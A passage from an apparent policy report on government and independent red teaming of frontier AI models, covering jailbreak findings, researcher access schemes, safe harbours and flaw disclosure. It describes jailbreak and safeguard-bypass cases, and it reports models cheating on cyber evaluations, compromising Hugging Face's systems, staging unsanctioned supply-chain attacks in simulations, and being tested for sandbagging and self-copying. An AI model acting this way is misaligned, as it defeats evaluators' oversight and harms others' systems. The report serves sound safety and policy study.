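- chemistry and biology, including help with laboratory work that could contribute to a weapon;
- loss of control, meaning abilities that would help a model evade human oversight;
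- the strength of the safeguards that are supposed to prevent misuse.

AISI also studies wider effects on society, such as political persuasion and emotional dependence. CAISI's work with OpenAI has covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and other national security matters.

Within an area, testers usually start with cheap automated tests and move to expensive realistic ones. In biology, AISI's cheapest test is a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience score about 38% on it, so a model could do much better than they do. Because someone can know a lot of biology and still fail at laboratory work, AISI also has models write full laboratory protocols, which automated judges grade from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. To validate the scores, AISI had some of the protocols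 tried in a laboratory.

The most expensive tests involve people. In one study, AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the model clearly helped, though how much is uncertain. This kind of result is closer to what a government wants to know than a model's quiz score, because it measures how much the model helps someone without training.

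The simpler cyber security tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Harder tests use a cyber range, a network of computers built to resemble a real organisation's, where the model has to carry out a long series of steps without human help.

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and software tools for one model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) that the original set-up needed. A rushed test before release could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

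Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to check a success against the record of what the model did, and in October AISI released a tool called Transect to help them do this.

Testing safeguards depends much more on human attackers, and AISI often records the result as the number of hours an expert needed to find an attack that works.

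### Reporting, repairs and the decision to release

According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025), the institute attacks safeguards to help governments understand the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems, so the results go to both. During the most important phases of the Opus work, Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the testers and held frequent technical meetings.

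The government teams found several kinds of weakness in the classifiers, some before the models' release and some after. Anthropic patched one group of these weaknesses. When the testers developed a universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than fixing only that jailbreak. Anthropic also kept giving the institutes newer versions to attack, and in September 2025 it was still using one recent jailbreak to make improvements.

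This is good evidence that government testing changed a product, but weaker evidence that it did so before release. The institutes tested classifiers on Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. However, Anthropic did not date the individual repairs, so a reader can't tell which flaws it had fixed by launch.

The published agreements do not set a score that a model must reach. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged that the model had crossed it, chose the extra protections and decided to release it.

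Those protections included monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools, and stricter refusals for accounts that seemed risky. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributed part of the improvement in its safeguards to internal and external red teaming and the fixes that followed. The safety overview does not distinguish government testers' findings from those of others.

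Some of the largest changes followed an accident involving OpenAI's models. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after its models compromised Hugging Face's systems. It later added an alignment evaluation that a model has to go through before wider internal use. American officials can still pressure a developer, as they did when they delayed GPT-5.6, but that power doesn't come from CAISI's testing agreements.

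### Did the tests lead to fixes?

The clearest evidence comes from the 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, but did its main red teaming on the released version.

CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but after further analysis they built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

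The fix was quick, but it came after customers had begun using the vulnerable product. A test that ended on launch day would have missed the flaw. The case supports continuing government access after release at least as much as it supports requiring tests before release.

AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and found configuration errors that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. It found them because it tested the complete product rather than the model alone. OpenAI corrected the errors. AISI also found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors, which OpenAI kept as a test set to measure later improvements.

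Some of this work seems to have led to fixes in released products. VentureBeat reported that red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI used findings from its outside testing to write and deploy fixes before release. AISI played a prominent part in that testing, though it is unclear from the article whether AISI found all seven.

Almost all the public evidence of fixes comes from the companies. In NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI described its achievements but referred readers to the two developers' blog posts for the concrete improvements. A company has some reason to be honest about a flaw that a government body also knows about, but it will more readily publicize a flaw it fixed in a day than one it left alone. Neither government publishes a list of findings with the date of each repair. The evidence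 is enough to conclude that tests led to real fixes, but not to estimate what share of serious findings developers fixed before release.

### How long safeguards hold out

By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it extracted this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Judged only by whether AISI could find such a jailbreak, safeguards had not improved.

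Safeguards had become much harder to break, at least for some systems. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than 7 hours and a new attack, about 40 times as much effort.

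This comparison covers two anonymous systems, so it can't establish an industry trend. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent models. Protection also varied by subject within a single model. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of AISI said his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

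AISI attributes the better results to the resources developers deliberately put into defence. Developers trained models to refuse more reliably, added systems to monitor conversations, and repaired jailbreaks faster. AISI found that differences in capability, measured by a science benchmark, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI did not name the two systems in its main comparison, so readers can't trace the extra seven hours to particular fixes or tell how many of those fixes came before launch.

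Cyber defences may have improved since then. The New York Times reported that it took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in the spring of 2026, far longer than the 10 minutes Davies had given for harmful requests outside biology. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and probably different requests.

The seven-hour figure is for a professional attacker, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. However, in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work, hours of expert labour become a less useful measure of safety.

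The case for testing before release is stronger for models with downloadable weights than for a product like ChatGPT. Once people have copies, they can switch off the monitoring and remove the trained refusals, and the developer can't repair flaws in those copies. A finding after release may therefore come too late.

### What Mythos and other models could do

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 are among its most detailed on a single model. The institute published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and has since described the work as pre-deployment testing.

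Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

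With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the result is better read as evidence that the model can sometimes succeed than as a 30% success rate. The range was also easier than many real targets because it had no active defenders, little defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it initial access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

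The first version failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The increase from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck, but the newer version also finished a range that no model had finished before. AISI noted that its estimates can change meaningfully between versions of the same model. A legal duty to test "the model" once would have to specify which version counts and what happens when the developer keeps training it.

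Neither of AISI's accounts describes a change Anthropic made because of these results. Anthropic announced the restricted release before AISI published anything. AISI may have shared its findings with the company earlier, but the public evidence does not show that the test caused the restriction.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI reported no resulting change to that model either. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's standard set every time, even with a tight limit on tokens. Those tasks therefore couldn't measure the limit of its abilities, so AISI began building harder ranges with active defences.

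AISI also tested models in biology and chemistry. Models overtook its experts on open-ended biology questions in early 2024, and by the end of 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts. On questions about why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong, they scored almost 90% higher. But models still struggled with some complete design tasks that required combining many steps correctly. AISI published these figures as trends without linking them to particular launches, so they do not show whether any developer changed a model in response.

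AISI studies loss of control by measuring skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check. On 11 simplified tasks, the success rate rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by the summer of 2025. Models did better at the early stages, such as obtaining money, than at keeping a copy running. AISI also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Some models could do this when told to, but by December 2025 AISI had seen no model do it unprompted during its tests. AISI reported these results as warning signs to track and did not connect them to a fix in a particular product.

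The evaluation of GPT-6 Astra shows why external testing can be useful. OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many warnings as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

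Both results can be true, because a model might behave better across ordinary coding work and worse in a setting that could lead it to attack. OpenAI's users would want to know both, and only the government test provided the second. But AISI published that result 25 days after the launch, so it gives no evidence that the model was changed before release. In July, AISI and CAISI had also jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. That assessment compared abilities, which is mainly useful to governments, and did not look for flaws the developer could fix.

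### What government testers can do that others cannot

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. To judge whether a chatbot has revealed something dangerous about building one, a tester has to know which details matter, and many of them are secret. So university researchers and most AI company staff can't check the answers.

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of indicators to help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic said the agency had prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company's team.

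Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and deployed it on live Claude conversations. Anthropic said early data suggested the classifier performed well. The company got a working defence without receiving the secrets behind it. Because the classifier screens everyday use of Claude, it is evidence of a lasting fix rather than one tied to a particular launch. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

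CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. Experts from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Someone who knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks could judge whether a model's hacking skill would help those services or only repeat what they already do. Governments can also act on a result in ways a private tester can't. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on defence, so a finding about a new model can shape official warnings even if the developer changes nothing.

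Secret knowledge mattered less in most of the successes the companies have described. CAISI's team found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent by combining conventional computer security with knowledge of AI, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help. AISI's attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards relied on skilled red teamers, biosecurity experts and unusually deep access. A private group with the same people and access could probably have found many of the same problems, although a government also has to be able to hire such people.

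The case for a government tester is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons and the most advanced cyber operations, and weaker for ordinary jailbreaks. Classified work also leaves the public with less to check. For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its own *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

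## What can independent researchers do through API access?

Independent researchers can often publish findings that a government tester would keep private. But most get access to a model only after its release, with its safeguards on and under the same rules as any paying customer. Developers also run programs that pay testers, relax some safeguards or give early access to a model, but these restrict who can join and often what participants can reveal.

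### The routes to a model

The simplest route is the public API. Anyone in a country where Anthropic offers its models can open an account, pay, and send queries without asking the company first. A researcher can write a program that sends thousands of variations of a forbidden request and counts how often the model complies, or one that asks models from several companies the same questions.

Research access programmes pay for some of those queries. As of May 2026, successful applicants to Anthropic's programme usually got $1,000 of API credit for work on safety and alignment topics that the company considered a high priority, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* Anthropic received thousands of applications a month and did not reply to the people it turned down. In August 2026 OpenAI offered up to $1,000, valid for 12 months, and reviewed applications every three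 months. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits eligibility to non-profits and people affiliated with a university or other research organisation. Both programmes covered only models already available to the public, and neither exempted researchers from the ordinary usage policy.

Researchers in invited networks can get earlier access to models. OpenAI accepted applications to its Red Teaming Network until 1 December 2023. According to the company's answers to applicants, reposted in AI Pressroom's *OpenAI Red Teaming Network*, members could be asked to test a new model or one already in use. OpenAI paid them, chose who worked on each project, and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), though it published many of the findings itself. In December 2024, it let safety researchers apply for early access to its next frontier models. Anthropic reserves its unreleased models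 for a very limited number of testing partners.

Bug bounties are narrower. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that drew out detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted applicants can attack the company's latest model and classifiers for free, and they occasionally test unreleased classifiers. They sign an NDA and need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. That programme also requires an application and an NDA.

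Other programs are more open but cover different flaws. In March 2026 OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, and SecurityWeek put its top reward at $7,500. In July Anthropic opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of its model Fable 5. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes this channel as markedly more transparent than usual. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers about the same jailbreak.

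The newest route is restricted access for security professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced such a scheme in February 2026, and by April the company was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The scheme, now called Daybreak, had two levels in November 2026. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware. Red also covers penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must verify their identity and use a physical security key.

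Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, and individuals can apply only for the lowest. The middle tier is for penetration-testing firms and organisations' own red teams. The top tier is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Under an earlier scheme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its strongest model in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the aim was to let them fix flaws before models of similar ability became generally available.

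In these security schemes, "red teaming" means using the model to help attack computer networks, not attacking the model itself. The schemes could still help researchers, because approved users meet fewer refusals and see more of what the model can do. But an academic measuring how well a model writes exploits would need the higher tiers, which the companies designed for organisations that attack systems as part of their work. Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models.

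| Route | Who qualifies | What they can do | Before release? | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Almost any paying customer in a supported country | Query the model within the usage policy | No | The researcher, at some risk to the account |
| Research programmes | Applicants on approved topics | The same, with about $1,000 of credit | No | The researcher; OpenAI has a publication policy |
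| Invited networks | Experts the developer selects | Attack the models they are assigned | Sometimes | Mainly the developer |
| Private biology bounties | Approved applicants | Look for universal jailbreaks | Rarely; Anthropic sometimes tests future classifiers | The researcher only with the developer's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | Anyone | Report jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No | The researcher, after agreeing the timing |
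| Restricted security access | Verified individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for the rest | Use the model for authorised security work | Glasswing partners only | Depends on the scheme's terms |

### Discoveries that developers acted on

Researchers can find some important flaws with ordinary access. In late 2023, a team of outside researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to repeat certain words a thousand times. The model complied at first, then produced incoherent text that included pieces of names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025) reports that the team worked with OpenAI to get the flaw fixed before publishing. OpenAI had released the model widely without catching this privacy leak, which a user could trigger with a strange but simple request.

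A more disputed finding led to the export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert interviewed by The Atlantic and quoted by Willison (2026), Fable refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code. The testers then took some further steps by hand.

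Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

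Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor. Moussouris, who said the company was not paying her, agreed that the model had behaved as intended, though she relied on a copy of the report Anthropic had shared with her. The case shows that outsiders can get a safeguard changed within weeks, but a lone academic might not be able to do the same, because Amazon was an Anthropic partner and its report had reached the government.

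*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many other discoveries that outsiders made after release. Some researchers found weaknesses in how models handle languages with little training data. Others used developers' own APIs to retrain models and remove the models' safeguards without detection.

### What stands in a researcher's way

A chatbot's terms of service probably forbid a university researcher from measuring how easily someone could talk the chatbot into helping with a chemical weapon. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. Two years later, OpenAI's research programme listed red teaming as a subject it wanted to support, but still required researchers to follow its usage policies.

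A researcher who red teams Anthropic's models without an exemption could lose her account. Anthropic takes action when an organisation's rate of policy violations reaches a threshold. Nearly all of a red teamer's prompts break the policy, so she may be easier to catch than a criminal who hides a few harmful requests among ordinary ones. Anthropic also recommends that research groups share one account, so her colleagues could also lose access because of her tests. Researchers who work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask for an exemption through that employee, which favours people with contacts at the company.

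Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gave no refunds. Longpre and colleagues also warn that researchers might choose milder subjects to avoid trouble, though they found OpenAI's enforcement "often lax". Their evidence comes largely from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. It shows that suspensions happened but not how common they were, and it misses anyone who was too worried to start.

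Cost and usage limits restrict how thoroughly an independent researcher can test a model. If she asks a model 1,000 questions 100 times each, a $1,000 credit leaves one cent per query. Tests in which a model works for hours on a simulated network cost far more. Developers also cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. AISI raised a model's cyber scores by spending two weeks improving its instructions and tools, so a researcher who can't do that much work may underestimate what a model can do.

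Other researchers may then be unable to repeat her experiment. Longpre and colleagues argue that rigorous work needs continued access to a fixed model, but developers update and retire their models. Anthropic's bounty hunters, for example, use an alias that points to whatever model and classifiers are live. An attack that worked in March could fail in May without anyone telling the researcher what had changed. Anyone who tried to reproduce the Amazon result in July 2026 would almost always have failed because of the new classifier.

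Outsiders also struggle to tell which part of a product they have tested, because a refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. A researcher who counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable's would be measuring the wrong model. Cyber researchers' requests would often be rerouted this way, because Anthropic set Fable to block penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work by default.

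Finally, a researcher could face legal action under two American laws identified by Longpre and colleagues. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. How either law applies to a jailbreak is uncertain, but OpenAI has already argued that testing its model amounted to hacking, after the New York Times ran such tests and sued it over copyright.

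Criminal law is also a problem, although CyberScoop notes that in 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent companies from suing, and it leaves doubt about research on safety problems that are not traditional security flaws, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

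### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The company would treat their research as authorised access, waive the terms of service that forbid it, and bring no claim against them for getting around its safeguards. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

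A technical safe harbour would protect a researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise research, offer an appeal after a suspension, and restore wrongly suspended accounts. It would also run an access programme with independent review, and could not turn down a study to avoid embarrassment.

In return, researchers would test only the covered systems, avoid harming users or their privacy, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Any researcher who met these conditions would be protected, whoever she was, and the company could not be the sole judge of whether she had acted in good faith.

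One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection applies only after the fact, to people who can show that they followed the rules, so malicious use would remain as illegal as before. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account access, because if a company relaxes its monitoring for someone who turns out to want a pathogen, closing the account later does not remove the instructions that person already has. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups are hard to tell apart and suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own traceable API keys and would be responsible for any misuse. Meta had already used a similar arrangement to share social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary.

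Companies have adopted only parts of this. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. In August 2026, OpenAI's research programme allowed suspended researchers to appeal but did not exempt researchers from the rules that could lead to suspension. Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel gives researchers much of the freedom to publish that they want, but only for one model and one kind of harm.

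In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any organisation can adopt. It protects researchers only if the developer whose model they are testing has adopted it. The closest equivalent in public rules is the promise in the EU's Code of Practice not to retaliate against evaluators.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

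A safe harbour lets researchers look for flaws, but they also need somewhere to report them. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a careful researcher may have to fill in a different form for each developer. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and researchers from Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions, proposes a standard flaw report with rules of good conduct, legal and technical safe harbours, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to every affected company and track the repairs (summarised in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, 2025).

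Software security has had a similar centre, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. It accepts vulnerability reports, contacts the affected companies and arranges a period of secrecy while they prepare a fix. Researchers can publish afterwards, so no company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced a prototype of the AI version, FLARE-AI, on 1 July. Someone reporting a flaw fills in at least six fields, with up to 30 more if they apply, and chooses recipients from a list of developers, security bodies and incident databases that the flaw may concern. The system produces one machine-readable report for all of them. At launch, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but this does not commit them to act on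 the reports.

The channels for reporting jailbreaks were still poor in August 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report them, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded them from their disclosure programmes. Google said it did so because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

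Barton-Cooper had tested one of these channels himself. In October 2025 he emailed xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may fear creating a record that could help someone sue them for negligence. That is plausible, but an understaffed inbox would also explain why no one wrote back.

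They also criticise the NDAs. Temporary secrecy makes sense, since criminals can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. A permanent ban is harder to justify, because it can stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same flaw, and it prevents the public from learning how long a repair took. Both authors have a personal stake in better terms. Gleave, for example, runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But Anthropic's own bounty rules confirm their main complaint by restricting disclosure of even resolved flaws.

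Companies have made more progress on grading flaws. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. If the attacker gains nothing, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors. A shared scale would make it harder for one company to dismiss a flaw that another treats as critical, although the developer would still usually do the grading.

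### What a legal right of access could look like

In all these schemes the developer decides who gets in. A law could give that decision to a regulator, as Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It entitles vetted researchers to data that these companies hold privately. An application goes through four steps:

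1. The researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator, either at home or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The coordinator in the platform's country makes the final decision.
2. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed her funding and can keep the data secure. Her project must concern systemic risks in the EU and need the data she asks for, and she must promise to publish the results free of charge.
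3. If she qualifies, the regulator sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue only that it lacks the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

A separate provision gives researchers, including those at non-profits, access to data that is already public on the platform, without this vetting.

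Such a right can be slow to take effect. The EU adopted the Act in 2022, but researchers could not use it to request private data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force. Platforms also resisted sharing public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with incomplete or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. X's terms of service had forbidden eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, much as AI companies' terms forbid jailbreaks.

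A similar law for AI could require a developer to give vetted researchers an unchanging version of a model, a reasonable number of queries and protection from account suspension. The duty to publish would be a large change from the private bounties, though the law would have to allow a delay in publication while the developer fixed a dangerous flaw.

Two parts of Article 40 would fit AI badly. Vetting each project could take longer than the 30 days that the US order allows for government access, so a regulator who wanted researchers to test models before release would have to approve the researchers in advance. Developers would also have a stronger security objection than social media companies. A platform hands over records of what its users have already done, but a model with weakened safeguards could give a researcher, or anyone who stole her login, new instructions for a weapon.

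## How much access do outside testers need, and what does it put at risk?

A successful jailbreak proves that a model can give a dangerous answer, but a failed attempt proves much less, because a safeguard may have hidden the answer or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Most arguments for giving outside testers more than an ordinary account rely on this difference. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, in which testers miss a real danger. It can also reduce false alarms, because testers can repeat a surprising result and find its cause.

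Access for outside testers has three aspects: what they can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they have. A company can be generous with one and restrictive with another.

### Reaching into the model

In this scheme, a researcher with a public API account counts as having no access before release. Black-box access before release is much better, because the company can also provide a helpful-only model, checkpoints from different points in training, the model's full written reasoning (its chain of thought) and a way to turn the filters off. When a model does badly, its reasoning may show whether it lacked the skill or refused to use it.

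No tester can try more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so black-box results depend heavily on the tester's ingenuity. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries on average. The chance that a tester never sees that answer in 1,000 tries is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. If users send the prompt a million times, they will get the dangerous answer about 100 times.

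Grey-box access can let a tester see the model's token probabilities. She can then multiply the probabilities of each token in a dangerous answer to get the probability of the whole answer, without waiting for the model to produce it. She still has to consider other wordings of the same answer. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or further training on examples the tester chooses. If a little fine-tuning brings out a skill the model had not shown, the model probably had most of that skill already.

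White-box access adds activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Testers can search them for signs of deception, or alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes. Gradients show how a small change to any of the model's numbers would affect its output, so an automated attack can use them to move towards a forbidden answer instead of guessing.

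### Information and time

Companies can tell testers about a model's training data, the tools and instructions it will run with, their safeguards, and their own test results. They may share no more than an assurance about those results. In 2025 OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could not verify this. Full reports and transcripts of a company's tests would let a tester check whether a model scored low because it lacked an ability or because the test failed to bring it out.

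The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days, or about 28 calendar days, as enough time for most evaluations, and normally expects at least that much. The American executive order offers the government a similar period, at most 30 days. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities using existing tools, and usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

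Longer tests can delay a release, and the company may change the model so much during four weeks of testing that the results no longer describe the version it ships.

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, which they call AL1, AL2 and AL3.

| Level | What the tester gets | What she can establish | What she can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
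| AL1 | Black-box access, including a helpful-only model and full reasoning; basic information, with more detail on safeguards; at least 20 working days | That the model has a particular dangerous ability, or that a particular attack gets past its safeguards | That the model lacks an ability she failed to draw out |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, fine-tuning and the filters' responses; details of the company's test methods; at least 20 working days | Roughly how often rare behaviour occurs, and a more reliable upper estimate of the model's abilities | Whether the model has hidden behaviour that leaves no trace in these tests |
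| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and direct access to the filters; full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 working days | Whether the company's own results hold up, and sometimes whether the model is hiding an ability | That no dangerous behaviour remains |

The scheme is somewhat inconsistent about time. Charnock and colleagues write that AL1 testers have too little time to design their own tests, yet they set the same minimum time for AL1 and AL2.

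Charnock and colleagues intend the levels as an interpretation of the Code of Practice, which asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. They treat AL1 as the minimum and think it might suit a minor update. AL2 might suit a model with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 a model whose abilities are a step change or whose release depends on the test results. By this interpretation, GPT-6 Astra would be a candidate for AL3 because of its "Critical" cyber rating.

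Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for companies, partly because developers have already offered many of its elements. But their examples of developers offering fine-tuning and token probabilities date from 2023, when models were much less dangerous. A company could reasonably have let outsiders fine-tune a 2023 model and still hesitate to let them fine-tune one that can attack well-protected networks.

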